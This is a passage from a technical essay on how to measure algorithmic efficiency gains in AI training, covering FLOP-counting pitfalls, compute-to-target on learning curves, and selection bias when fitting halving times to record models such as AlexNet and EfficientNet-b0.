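Among the base models, which are the versions before post-training, the newer one scores higher on only 5 of 15 tests, although most of the gaps are small. After post-training, the newer model is clearly ahead, but it answers in a "thinking" mode, writing out long reasoning first. (The Qwen Team used subsets of the last two tests for the post-trained versions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the base scores.) Much of the newer model's lead thus comes from post-training and from the extra computation it uses to answer each question. During post-training, it learned from larger Qwen3 models, whose own compute is missing from the total.

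### Common errors and their size

Counting a multiply-add as one operation in one estimate and two in another introduces a factor-of-two error. Inconsistent labels on counting tools make this mistake easy. An early release of *pytorch-OpCounter*, the program that Hernandez and Brown used, labels its counts "FLOPs", while the later table on Ecosyste.ms lists nearly the same numbers as "MACs" (multiply-accumulates). Epoch AI counts each multiply-add as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers usually state chip speeds.

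Training compute is proportional to the number of epochs, so an error in the epoch count causes the same percentage error in the compute estimate. In OpenAI's calculations, AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, VGG for 74 and a large ResNet for 128. Assuming 90 epochs for all three would overstate VGG's compute by 22% and understate ResNet's by 30%.

The work in a convolutional layer grows with the number of pixels, so a network that trains on images 299 pixels wide instead of 224 does about 1.8 times as much work per image. A layer takes 2 × output positions × K² × C × D operations, where K is the width of the filter, C the number of input channels and D the number of filters. OpenAI's worked example for DQN, a game-playing network, has this form. Epoch AI's documentation instead squares the image's height and width and omits K, which must be a slip. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 13 × 13 grid, this gives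 a result 19 times too high.

Number formats affect only the hardware method, because a chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number has. Epoch AI uses a language model to sort training runs by format, and the model made errors on 4% of 192 test cases. Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so FLOP totals exclude the gains from less precise arithmetic, which its *Data on AI Models* puts at a factor of 8 over ten years.

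Some published scores come from an ensemble, several networks whose predictions the researchers combine. Seq2Seq, for example, got its best translation score from five networks together. OpenAI counted a single network, at 7.3 to 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP, while Hernandez and Brown used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times as much. Hernandez and Brown were probably right to count all five networks, provided that the target is also the ensemble's score.

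The largest discrepancy involves two versions of Google's neural translation system. OpenAI estimated 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP for the version that Google put into service, while Hernandez and Brown use 1.4 × 10^20, 49 times less, for the research version. OpenAI knew only that the version in service had trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, for one epoch instead of ten. That implied 10 to 100 times more compute, so OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100.

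### The two figures for AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, the same as OpenAI's count. Replacing the 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP from the retraining with this figure seems to raise the improvement from 44-fold to 78-fold and shorten the halving time from 15.4 to 13.4 months.

That calculation mixes the two ways of counting a multiply-add. With EfficientNet-b0's compute in the same unit as the 4.7 × 10^17, the improvement is 39-fold. A second counting tool, Sovrasov's *ptflops* (2018), supports this reading. It lists 0.72 billion multiply-adds per image for AlexNet and 0.41 billion for EfficientNet-b0, close to the 0.77 and 0.39 billion that Hernandez and Brown used. The GPU-time estimate for AlexNet, which doesn't depend on how multiply-adds are counted, is 5.0 × 10^17. The remaining difference between 39 and 44 comes from small discrepancies, such as rounding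 ImageNet to 1.2 million images instead of using 1.28 million.

### Retraining old models or reading their papers

Retraining avoids most of these problems, because the researcher can apply one counting rule to every network and see the accuracy after each epoch, whereas a paper often gives only the final accuracy and enough detail to estimate the total compute. But retraining is practical only for small models. By the estimate above, Qwen2.5-72B used about 16 million times as much compute as AlexNet. Retrained copies can also perform differently from the originals, as with ShuffleNet v1. The gap was wider for MobileNet v2, whose copy reached 68.5% top-1 accuracy against 72.0% in the original paper, while the copy of MobileNet v1 did slightly better than the original.

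Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations from their data partly because they found the reported performance unreliable, and the MobileNet v2 result supports this. They also argue that Hernandez and Brown understate progress because old designs benefit from modern software, such as faster libraries for Nvidia chips. This second argument seems weak when compute is measured by counting operations. A faster library performs the same multiplications in less time, so it would distort an estimate based on GPU time but not a FLOP count. Modern code can reduce the count in other ways, for example through better initial parameter values, as probably happened with AlexNet.

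They also took at most three of the top models from each paper and left out all networks that came from architecture search, and these two rules may matter more. The second rule excludes EfficientNet-b0, without which Hernandez and Brown's series would end with ShuffleNet v2 and a factor of 25. The first rule favours large networks, since a paper's most accurate model is usually one of its biggest, but several of the compute records belong to small networks.

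### Models with no usable figure

In 2018 OpenAI could confirm most of its estimates with the researchers who had trained the models. By 2025, leading developers had stopped publishing the basic inputs for such estimates. The Qwen3 report compares its models with those of competitors and lists parameter counts for the ones with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. It shows only dashes for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting operations requires the number of parameters and training tokens, and the hardware method requires details of the chips and the training time. Some of Epoch AI's figures for closed models are based on leaks, or on statements as vague as "months" of training and "trillions" of data points.

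As a fallback for closed models, Epoch AI fits curves of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would match the closed model's scores. This gives a rough estimate, but it can't be used to measure a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, because the estimate is itself derived from scores. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so those estimates also assume a level of efficiency. Epoch AI marks entries estimated this way and warns researchers to exclude them when studying how scores relate to compute.

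The database covered over 3,000 models in September 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, over 3,700 by 24 November 2026. But a model without a compute estimate can't appear on a graph of compute over time. Epoch AI also notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its criteria for notable models. So the data tend to lack both the closed models that often reach a score first and some of the small models that later reach it with the least compute.

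These gaps can bias the trend in either direction. Suppose a closed model reaches a target score in January with 100 units of compute, an open model reaches it in June with 400, and another open model reaches it the next January with 50. The true minimum compute halves in a year. A researcher who has no figure for the closed model will see an eightfold fall in seven months, which is a halving time of 2.3 months. If the missing figure is instead the one for the 50-unit model, the researcher will see no progress.

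## When a model first reaches the target

A total reconstructed from a paper usually covers the whole training run. Compute-to-target covers only the part before the model first reaches the target score, and the two can be far apart. Let S_i(F) be the score of model i after F floating-point operations. A plot of this score against F is the model's learning curve, and the crossing point is the smallest F at which the curve reaches the target s:

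c_i(s) = min { F : S_i(F) ≥ s }.

If the whole run takes F_i operations and model i first reaches the score s a fraction f of the way through, then c_i(s) = f × F_i, provided that every step takes the same number of operations.

The base version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it matched the older Seq2Seq system about 20% of the way through training, so it needed about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the target. Hernandez and Brown used this smaller figure to calculate a 61-fold saving in translation compute; the full training run would have given only a 12-fold saving. Similarly, counting only the training AlphaZero needed to match AlphaGo Zero raises its saving from 4.4-fold to 7.9-fold.

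### Reading the curve

Researchers usually test a model only at intervals during training, often on saved copies called checkpoints, so the model first reaches the target somewhere between the last test below it and the first test at or above it. Hernandez and Brown recorded this point in whole epochs. The rounding hardly matters for AlexNet, which took 90 epochs. But EfficientNet-b0's recorded 4 epochs could mean anything from just over 3 to 4, which would put the efficiency factor between 44 and 59.

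Interpolation narrows the gap. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) smoothed each training curve over ten steps, then interpolated it to estimate the loss at any amount of compute. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better here too.) This works well if the curve accurately reflects what the model could do at each point, but often it doesn't.

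### The learning rate decides when the score jumps

A high learning rate gives fast early progress, but the network keeps overshooting, so its score stays lower than it would if the network settled. The score jumps when developers lower the rate, which they do at the end of the run because they care about the final score. The point at which a model first reaches a modest target can therefore depend more on the learning rate schedule than on the model.

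In their first attempts, Hernandez and Brown found that many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Replacing the sudden drops with a smooth decline often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, and they saw no meaningful difference in final accuracy. A gain of that size would move the crossing from epoch 31 to between about epochs 8 and 16, and eleven of the fourteen later networks they retrained crossed between epochs 7 and 16. GoogLeNet crossed at epoch 8 and has an efficiency factor of 4.3. If it had crossed at epoch 31, the factor would have been 1.1.

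The smooth schedule was still designed for a run of 90 epochs. If it lowered the learning rate by the same percentage every epoch, for a thousandfold reduction in all, the rate was still above half its starting value at epoch 8. A run planned to stop there would have lowered the rate sooner and probably reached the target sooner. Hernandez and Brown similarly argue that developers had tuned only AlexNet for AlexNet's level of accuracy, so tuning the other models for it could only increase the gains.

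EfficientNet-b0 depends on its schedule in another way. Its original recipe began with five epochs of warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Its developers cut this to one epoch for the comparison. With the original warm-up, the rate would still have been climbing at epoch 4. It is hard to say how much later the model would have reached the target, but if it had taken 8 epochs, the factor would have been 22 and EfficientNet-b0 would not have been a record model.

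### Checkpoints from long language-model runs

Many language models have used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of its peak by the planned end of training. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules from 1 to 5 times as long as the actual run, and performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) explains that if the schedule is too long, training ends before the model has finished settling, and if it is too short, the learning rate falls before the model has made enough progress.

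A checkpoint 30% of the way through a long run understates what a run planned to end there could have achieved. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size with four learning-rate schedule lengths and found that the lowest loss at each amount of compute always came from the last 15% of a run. They argue that earlier work on scaling was misled because it judged short training from the middle of schedules made for 130 billion tokens. This made short training look worse than it was, which contributed to the advice to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. It was probably not the only cause, since *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that long warm-ups and large batches can also make the lowest achievable loss look too high.

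A schedule known as warmup-stable-decay largely avoids the problem by holding the learning rate constant after warm-up and lowering it only in a short final cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a cooldown over 10–20% of the steps matches the cosine schedule, and that 5% nearly did so in a run of 200,000 steps. Consistent with this, *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the best share of steps for the cooldown shrinks as runs get longer.

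Because a cooldown can start from any earlier checkpoint, one constant-rate run can provide finished scores at many training lengths. For example, getting a finished score at every 20,000 steps up to 200,000 takes 1.1 million steps with ten separate cosine runs. One constant-rate run with ten branches takes 380,000 steps if cooldown makes up the last 20% of each model's training. The compute-to-target of a branch includes the shared part up to the branching point and the branch's own cooldown, because a developer would need that much compute to train the model alone.

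*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) cites DeepSeek and Kimi models as examples of recent large systems that use this kind of schedule. Their raw learning curves still need careful interpretation, because checkpoints from the constant phase have had no cooldown. In one test with a billion-parameter model, some benchmark scores rose noticeably when the cooldown began, though others did not. If only the raw checkpoints exist, averaging the parameters of neighbouring ones recovers part of the gain from a cooldown. The 2024 study found that such averages from cosine runs came close to the results of separately trained shorter runs.

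Measuring mid-run may not affect two methods equally, even if they share a schedule. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls. *ZEMA* (2026), which introduces a new optimiser, warns that its mid-run values are not what a run ending there would produce, but it seems too confident in treating the comparison between optimisers as unaffected.

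Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, recommend giving each method a fixed budget, finishing the schedule within it and measuring only at the end. That yields a score for a given budget, so finding the budget for a given score takes several runs. Their baseline T5 language model scored 38.3 on a test of following instructions after a 12-hour run and 39.5 after a separate 24-hour run. For a target of 39.0, interpolation on a logarithmic time scale gives

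12 × 2^((39.0 − 38.3) / (39.5 − 38.3)) ≈ 18 hours.

Wen and colleagues do much the same. They fit a curve to the standard optimiser's final losses at different amounts of training data, then solve for the amount it would need to match a competing optimiser's loss.

The nanoGPT speedrun counts only finished runs with a loss of 3.28 or lower. An entrant whose better method brings the loss below 3.28 shortens the training schedule until the run just meets the target. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a small change to the attention mechanism that allowed a cut of 30 steps and brought the record to 81.2 seconds.

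### AlexNet's last 28 epochs

The target in the ImageNet study was AlexNet's final accuracy, which AlexNet reached only at the end of its training run, when it was barely improving. The later networks passed that accuracy while they were still improving quickly.

Hernandez and Brown report that AlexNet had 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, or 99.6% of its final 79.1%. The last 28 epochs used nearly a third of the compute and added 0.3 points. If AlexNet's training had stopped at epoch 62, the efficiency factor would be

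44 × 62/90 ≈ 30.

The halving time over seven years would rise from 15.4 to about 17.1 months. The target would also have been slightly easier for EfficientNet-b0, but this could change the result only if the model had passed 78.8% an epoch earlier.

The correction can also raise the factor. If AlexNet had trained for another 90 epochs and gained another tenth of a point, the factor could have been about 88, even though the later networks would have faced only a very slightly harder target. The factor of 44 therefore partly reflects how long AlexNet kept training after its accuracy had nearly stopped improving. Hernandez and Brown saw no simple way to remove this effect and chose to point it out. One could set the target a little below the baseline's final score, where its curve is steeper, but would then have to choose how far below.

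This bias makes progress look faster, but the long schedules of the later networks make it look slower. Nobody has measured how large that second effect is after the smoothing, so the figure of 30 that results from the 62-epoch correction should not be treated as the true one.

### Finished runs as upper bounds

Most papers report a final score and enough detail to calculate total compute, but no learning curve. If the final score is above the target, the model reached the target during the run, so the total is an upper bound on the compute needed: c_i(s) ≤ F_i. If the final score is below the target, there is no crossing to record, although longer training might have produced one.

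AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, assigns an infinite time to runs that miss the target, so a near miss is treated the same as a run that falls far short. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) found that the optimiser Muon rose from sixth place to first when they made the targets 12% easier.

The effect of an upper bound on the efficiency factor depends on which model it applies to. If the target is the baseline's final score and only the later model overshoots it, the calculated factor is a lower bound. The Transformer's 12-fold saving was a lower bound of this kind, and it was too low by a factor of five. If the baseline overshoots as well, the real factor could be higher or lower than the calculated one. Suppose the baseline's run took 100 units of compute and the later model's took 20, which suggests a fivefold gain. The real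 gain is 1.7-fold if they reached the target at 30 and 18 units, but almost 24-fold if they reached it at 95 and 4.

The bound is tight when a developer aims for the target. nanochat is an open-source project that times how quickly a model can match GPT-2 on a combined test score. Its target is 0.2565, and four successive records from early 2026 ended between 0.2571 and 0.2602. These overshoots are small enough that the compute used in the finished run is a reasonable estimate of the compute needed to reach the target. Studies of benchmark indices try to limit the gap in a similar way by including only models whose scores fall in a band around the target.

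A model can finish far above the target and still reach it late in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B ended far above the older Qwen2.5-72B's 49.0% on graduate-level science questions, but its base version apparently fell short of that score. It therefore probably passed 49.0% during post-training, after about nine-tenths of its compute had been used. As with a cooldown, a developer aiming for 49.0% could have started post-training earlier, so its total compute may still be well above what the recipe needed.

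### Models of the wrong size

Even when we know exactly when a network reaches the target during training, a network of a different size may reach it with less compute. Hernandez and Brown reached AlexNet's level with 2.1 times less compute just by shrinking ResNet-50. They tested larger and smaller versions of ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 and judged that both were already close to the right size, so their figures for these two probably include little unnecessary compute.

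For language models, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their final losses gives an idea of the cost:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third the penalty for little data. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, gets a loss of 1.99 from the formula. Other sizes could reach the same loss with different amounts of data, and the 6 × N × D shortcut gives the compute:

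| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 billion | 15 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 16 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 65 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 |

A model of the optimal size needs about a quarter of Gopher's compute to reach the target. A model four times as large needs 1.5 times that minimum, and one a quarter of the optimal size needs almost three times the minimum. Below about 1.6 billion parameters, the penalty for limited model size alone exceeds the allowance, so no amount of data is enough.

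These numbers are rough because the exponents are rounded and this formula gives a smaller optimal size than the other two methods in the same paper. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives 40 billion parameters, while the others give about 70 billion. Still, an old model that was far too large for its score is an easy baseline to beat, so part of the later fall in compute comes from choosing a better size. That is a real improvement in method, but developers can make it only once for a given target.

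### Noise and test conditions

Two runs of the same recipe give different curves because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows two ResNet-50 runs that ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. Their curves cross repeatedly, even when each shows only the best result so far, so which run was faster depends on the target. Dahl and colleagues define training time as the time until a run first reaches the target. When the curve is noisy, a run can meet this definition through a brief chance fluctuation, and frequent testing makes that more likely.

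Noise in the score matters more when the curve is flatter. If the score rises by b points for each doubling of compute, an error of δ points changes the estimated compute by a factor of 2^(δ/b). In the T5 example from Kaddour and colleagues, b was 1.2 points and the larger standard deviation between runs was 0.4, so an error of one standard deviation changes the estimated training time by about 26%. Their BERT model's score on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose only 0.5 points between 12 and 24 hours of training, and the 24-hour runs had a standard deviation of 1.1. An error of one standard deviation there changes the estimate by a factor of 4.6, so a single run would be a very unreliable guide to when the model reached the target.

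Taking the minimum over many models makes this worse because it tends to select lucky runs. AlgoPerf runs five separate studies and scores the median of their best times, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025). Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a contest to reach a target loss in the fewest steps, in which results must clear a statistical noise threshold so that entrants can't win by trying random seeds until one works.

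Differences in testing also move the crossing point, even when training stays the same. If the target had been AlexNet's published 83.0%, which may come from a more lenient test with several crops, the retrained AlexNet would never have reached it, and neither would SqueezeNet, which ended at 80.6%. Prompts cause the same problem for language models, because some published scores come from questions alone and others from prompts that include a few worked examples. If the examples add three points on a test where scores rise three points per doubling of compute, the model seems to need half as much compute. To compare crossing points, the old and new models therefore need to be tested on the same questions with the same prompt.

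## Fitting a halving time to a few record models

A researcher who has each model's publication date and compute-to-target can pick out the record models and draw a line through them. Its slope gives the halving time. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It needs little mathematics, but a target often has only a handful of records, and every record after the first was selected because its compute was low.

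### Picking the records

A model is a record if it reaches the target with less compute than every model released before it. The first model to reach the target is always a record. If several models come out on the same day, only the one that needs the least compute can be a record.

In the ImageNet study, Hernandez and Brown could count any network that passed AlexNet's accuracy during training, because they could see when it did so. Researchers studying language models usually have only final scores, so they need a rule for which finished models to count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), counts every model that scores at or above the target. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, count only models within a narrow band of capability. They start from the first model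 in the band whose training compute they know, look for later ones that used less compute, and fit a line if there are at least three records.

A band around the target score excludes models that score far above it, even though those models also reached the target and one of them may have used the least compute.

### The line through six ImageNet records

A steady halving time gives a straight line if one plots the logarithm of compute against time. Let t be the number of years since AlexNet and y the number of halvings so far, which is log2 of the efficiency factor. Least squares chooses the line y = a + bt that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

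b = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²,

and the halving time in months is 12/b. With the dates and factors in OpenAI's repository, the data are:

| Record model | Date | Years (t) | Halvings (y) | Halvings on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 June 2012 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GoogLeNet | 17 Sept 2014 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.88 |
| MobileNet v1 | 17 April 2017 | 4.88 | 3.46 | 3.84 |
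| ShuffleNet v1 | 3 July 2017 | 5.09 | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 30 June 2018 | 6.08 | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 28 May 2019 | 6.99 | 5.46 | 5.45 |

The numerator is 25.75 and the denominator is 33.81, so b is 0.762 halvings a year. This gives a halving time of 15.75 months and an annual factor of 1.7. Using only the first and last records gives a halving time of 15.4 months with the rounded factor of 44, or 15.3 months with the unrounded ratio of the repository's compute figures.

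The two methods agree so closely partly because the series ends on a record, which lowers the estimated halving time. On 27 May 2019, the lowest known compute was still ShuffleNet v2's, at one twenty-fifth of AlexNet's after seven years, which gives a halving time of about 18 months. EfficientNet-b0 appeared the next day and reduced the estimate to 15.4 months.

The fitted halving time also depends on the start date. The repository dates AlexNet to June 2012, but the conference that published the paper took place in December. Moving AlexNet to early December shortens the fitted halving time to 14.8 months.

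AlexNet has the most influence on the line because its date is furthest from the average. If its compute were wrong by a factor of two, the halving time would be 13.5 or 18.8 months, depending on the direction of the error. The same error in MobileNet v1, whose date is close to the average, would give 15.4 or 16.2 months.

### Leaving out one model at a time

A common check is to repeat the calculation with each model removed in turn. The simple version deletes one record and refits the line to the other five. However, MIRI points out that the researcher should pick the records again before refitting, because removing one can turn other models into records. For ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown list the compute of all sixteen networks, so both versions are possible if the researcher dates the non-record networks by their papers.

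| Model removed | Halving time from the other five records (months) | Halving time with records picked again (months) | New records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.9 | 11.8 | VGG-11 |
| GoogLeNet | 15.4 | 14.4 | ResNet-18, SqueezeNet |
| MobileNet v1 | 15.6 | 15.6 | None |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 16.0 | 16.5 | MobileNet v2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 15.6 | 15.6 | None |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 15.8 | 15.8 | None |

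The simple version makes the trend look very stable, with halving times of 15.4 to 16.9 months. Picking the records again widens the range to 11.8 to 16.5 months, mostly because of AlexNet. Without AlexNet, the first network to reach the target is VGG-11, which used even more compute, so the line becomes much steeper.

This check shows whether the trend depends on a single model. It can fail if two early models both used compute inefficiently, because removing either one leaves the other to start the series. It also doesn't correct for selection, because the records are still minima whether they are drawn from fifteen networks or sixteen.

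### The usual confidence interval

The six records scatter around their line by about 0.31 halvings, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.053 halvings a year. With six points and two fitted numbers, the 95% confidence interval that statistical software reports extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the slope, from 0.61 to 0.91 halvings a year. This corresponds to a halving time of 13 to 20 months.

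This interval isn't valid. The formula assumes that each point could have landed above or below the line and that the errors are independent. But each record has to be lower than the one before it, so a line fitted to two or more records always falls, even if methods never improved. An interval that excludes zero therefore isn't evidence of progress.

The records also depend on one another, because an unusually low one prevents later models from becoming records. MobileNet v2, at 20.2 × 10^15 operations, would have been a record if ShuffleNet v1 hadn't already reached the score with 12.9 × 10^15. The two ShuffleNets also share much of their design, so they are hardly independent evidence.

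Selecting only the records also hides most of the scatter. A line through all sixteen networks has a halving time of 13.7 months, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 23 months, which is wider than the interval for the six records despite the ten extra points. The sixteen networks typically lie a factor of 2.1 from their line, while the records lie only a factor of 1.2 from theirs. The line through all sixteen can't replace the line through the records, because it describes typical published networks instead of those that needed the least compute, but it does suggest that the interval for the records is too narrow.

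The different choices of dates, end points and records tried here give halving times from about 12 to 18 months. With six data points, that range is a fairer summary than a single figure with a decimal place, but it isn't a confidence interval.

### A falling minimum without any progress

Suppose that every model truly needs 100 units of compute to reach some target, and nobody ever finds a better method. The published estimates contain random errors with a typical size of a factor of two, meaning that about two-thirds of them fall between 50 and 200. More precisely, the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one halving. The lowest estimate then falls as more models come out:

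| Models so far | Expected error of the lowest estimate (halvings) | Apparent minimum (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 45 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 34 |
| 30 | −2.04 | 24 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 18 |

The expected minimum compute falls 1.8-fold as the number of models grows from 5 to 30. If those 25 extra models appeared within a year, the apparent halving time would be under 14 months, shorter than that of the ImageNet trend.

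The problem wouldn't show up as a shortage of records either. If all models are equally good, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of having the lowest estimate so far, and the thirtieth has one in thirty. Adding up these chances gives about four records among thirty models, enough for Ho and colleagues to fit a line. If the total number of models doubles every year, records don't become rarer over time, because each year's new models make up half of the total and so have a 50% chance of including the lowest estimate so far.

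Even Epoch AI's best grade, "Confident", implies errors of about a factor of two for estimates reconstructed from papers. With the errors implied by the next grade, "Likely", the false fall as the number of models grows from 5 to 30 would be about 3.4-fold.

Real progress weakens the effect. When new models truly need much less compute, old ones are unlikely to set the minimum, even if their estimates are too low. If progress and the number of new models per year are both steady, the minimum soon settles at a roughly constant distance below the true trend, which doesn't change the slope. The false steepness comes mainly from the start of the series, when there is only one model, and from periods when the number of new models per year is growing.

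Selection has little effect on the ImageNet result, because Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the networks and counted the operations. Even if their figures had random errors of 20%, the lowest of sixteen such errors would understate the compute by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so selection could explain at most that much of the 44-fold fall. Removing that factor would lengthen the first-to-last halving time from 15.4 to 16.8 months.

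Sports statisticians face the same problem. *Evolution of athletic records*, published in 2007, derives formulae for how records keep improving even if athletes' performance stays constant, and estimates that true improvements in world records occurred in only 20–50% of the disciplines studied. Even in a lucky race, though, the athlete did run the recorded time. Likewise, if models truly vary in how much compute they need, a larger pool tends to include one that needs less, and the lowest known compute really falls, although nobody has improved the methods. If the variation is just error in the estimates, the lowest known compute only appears to fall.

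### A wasteful first model

Selection makes the later records too low, and the first record can be too high because it has no competitors. Both errors make the fitted line too steep.

Suppose a good developer needs 100 units of compute in January 2020, 50 in January 2021 and 25 in January 2022. The true halving time is 12 months. If the first model uses 400 units and the other two use only what they need, the records are 400, 50 and 25. The fitted line falls by two halvings a year, so the halving time appears to be 6 months.

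If the second model is the wasteful one and uses 200 units, it doesn't set a record. The series still goes from 100 to 25 in two years, so the halving time is still 12 months. The method therefore filters out wasteful models unless they come first in the series.

If AlexNet were excluded, VGG-11 would be the first network in the study to reach the target, in early September 2014, with 368 × 10^15 operations. GoogLeNet, whose paper appeared 13 days later, needed 61 × 10^15, a sixth as much. The two groups had worked at the same time, so the difference came from their choices about size and design rather than from 13 days of progress.

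MIRI describes a similar pair of language models. At one target, the series starts with Grok 3, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a far lower compute estimate. MIRI acknowledges that algorithms can't have improved by an order of magnitude in one week.

Hernandez and Brown consider AlexNet's size optimal for the accuracy it reached, given its design, but its last 28 epochs of training wasted compute. Leaving them out lengthens the fitted halving time from 15.75 to 17.3 months.

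### Why short gaps explode

The annual factor is R^(12/T), so a gap of one month raises the efficiency factor R to the 12th power. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this is an improvement of about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year. They warn against interpreting it as algorithmic progress.

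Any error in the estimates is raised to the same power. If each of the two compute figures is typically off by a factor of two, their ratio is typically off by a factor of 2.7. The table shows the fivefold difference and this error after each is raised to that power.

| Gap between the models | Annual factor from a fivefold difference | Typical error in the annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 244 million | Factor of about 130,000 |
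| 3 months | 625 | Factor of 50 |
| 6 months | 25 | Factor of 7 |
| 1 year | 5 | Factor of 2.7 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 7 years | 1.3 | Factor of 1.15 |

Among the ImageNet records, ShuffleNet v1 came out only 11 weeks after MobileNet v1 and needed 1.9 times less compute. At that rate, the reduction over a full year would be a factor of 19. Over the following year, ShuffleNet v2 reduced the compute needed by a further factor of only 1.2. Fitting a line to all six records averages out such jumps.

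Errors in dates also matter more over short gaps, and OpenAI's repository has some. Five entries for its other three targets are dated January, although the papers came out in June, September or December. By those dates, the Transformer's ninefold saving over Google's translation system took 11.6 months, but the two papers were 8.5 months apart. Correcting the dates raises the annual factor from about 10 to 22. The gap for the 61-fold saving over Seq2Seq is also three months too long, but it spans three years, so correcting it raises the annual factor only from 3.9 to 4.4.

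### Remedies and their limits

Requiring a minimum time span, such as a year between the first and last record, removes the most absurd results but does not remove short gaps inside a longer series. The series that starts with VGG-11 covers almost five years and would pass this test, yet the drop in its first 13 days shortens the halving time to 11.8 months. Merging records that appear within a few months of one another, and keeping only the lowest, works better here because it removes VGG-11 and brings the halving time back to around 17 months. However, the length of the merging period is arbitrary, and too long a period would erase real breakthroughs.

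Simulation can show how much random error in the compute figures affects the result. The researcher multiplies every model's compute by a random factor, picks the records again, refits the line, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the slopes includes the effect of selection, which the textbook interval leaves out. The average slope isn't a corrected estimate, though, because the published figures already contain one set of errors and the simulation adds another. In the thirty-model example, the first set lowers the expected minimum by a factor of about 4, and the second by a further factor of 1.8.

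A more informative simulation starts from invented models with a known halving time, adds errors of a realistic size, and checks what halving time the method returns. This measures the bias, so the researcher can correct for it. The estimated bias still depends on the assumed size of the errors, the number of models in each year, and how much the models truly differ. Adding random errors also doesn't reproduce an error that affects all recent models in the same direction.

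Taking the median over many targets limits the effect of a few extreme slopes. Ho and colleagues fitted lines in ten capability bands and found annual factors from 2 to 400. The median of 10 is a better summary than the mean of 79, which is high because two bands gave 300 and 400.

But the ten bands aren't independent. The two with the extreme results overlap for two-thirds of their width, so they probably share some models. A median also can't remove a bias that affects most targets. The three-record rule may create such a bias, since it drops every target where too few later models beat the first one. Targets with slow progress are more likely to be dropped.

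Statisticians have studied the more basic problem of estimating a trend when only the records survive. Smith published a method in 1988 that treats the records as part of a longer series of yearly bests, and an article in the statistics magazine Significance applied it to the marathon. The best result is known for each year with a record, and for every other year it must have been worse than the standing record, which is also evidence about the trend. A line through six points ignores that evidence, because it treats the 31 months without a record after GoogLeNet only as a distance between two points.

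Smith's approach requires an assumption about how the yearly results scatter. Feuerverger and Hall (1996), in *On distribution-free inference for record-value data with trend*, found that such estimates are quite sensitive to a wrong assumption. They proposed a way to estimate the trend and the distribution of the errors together, without assuming the distribution's form. Their method is the closest match to the problem of a falling compute minimum, but six records are very few for estimating a whole distribution. Athletes also try to break records every year, whereas few developers after 2012 were trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little training compute as possible, so a year without a record may only mean that nobody tried.

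## Why the answer depends on the score chosen

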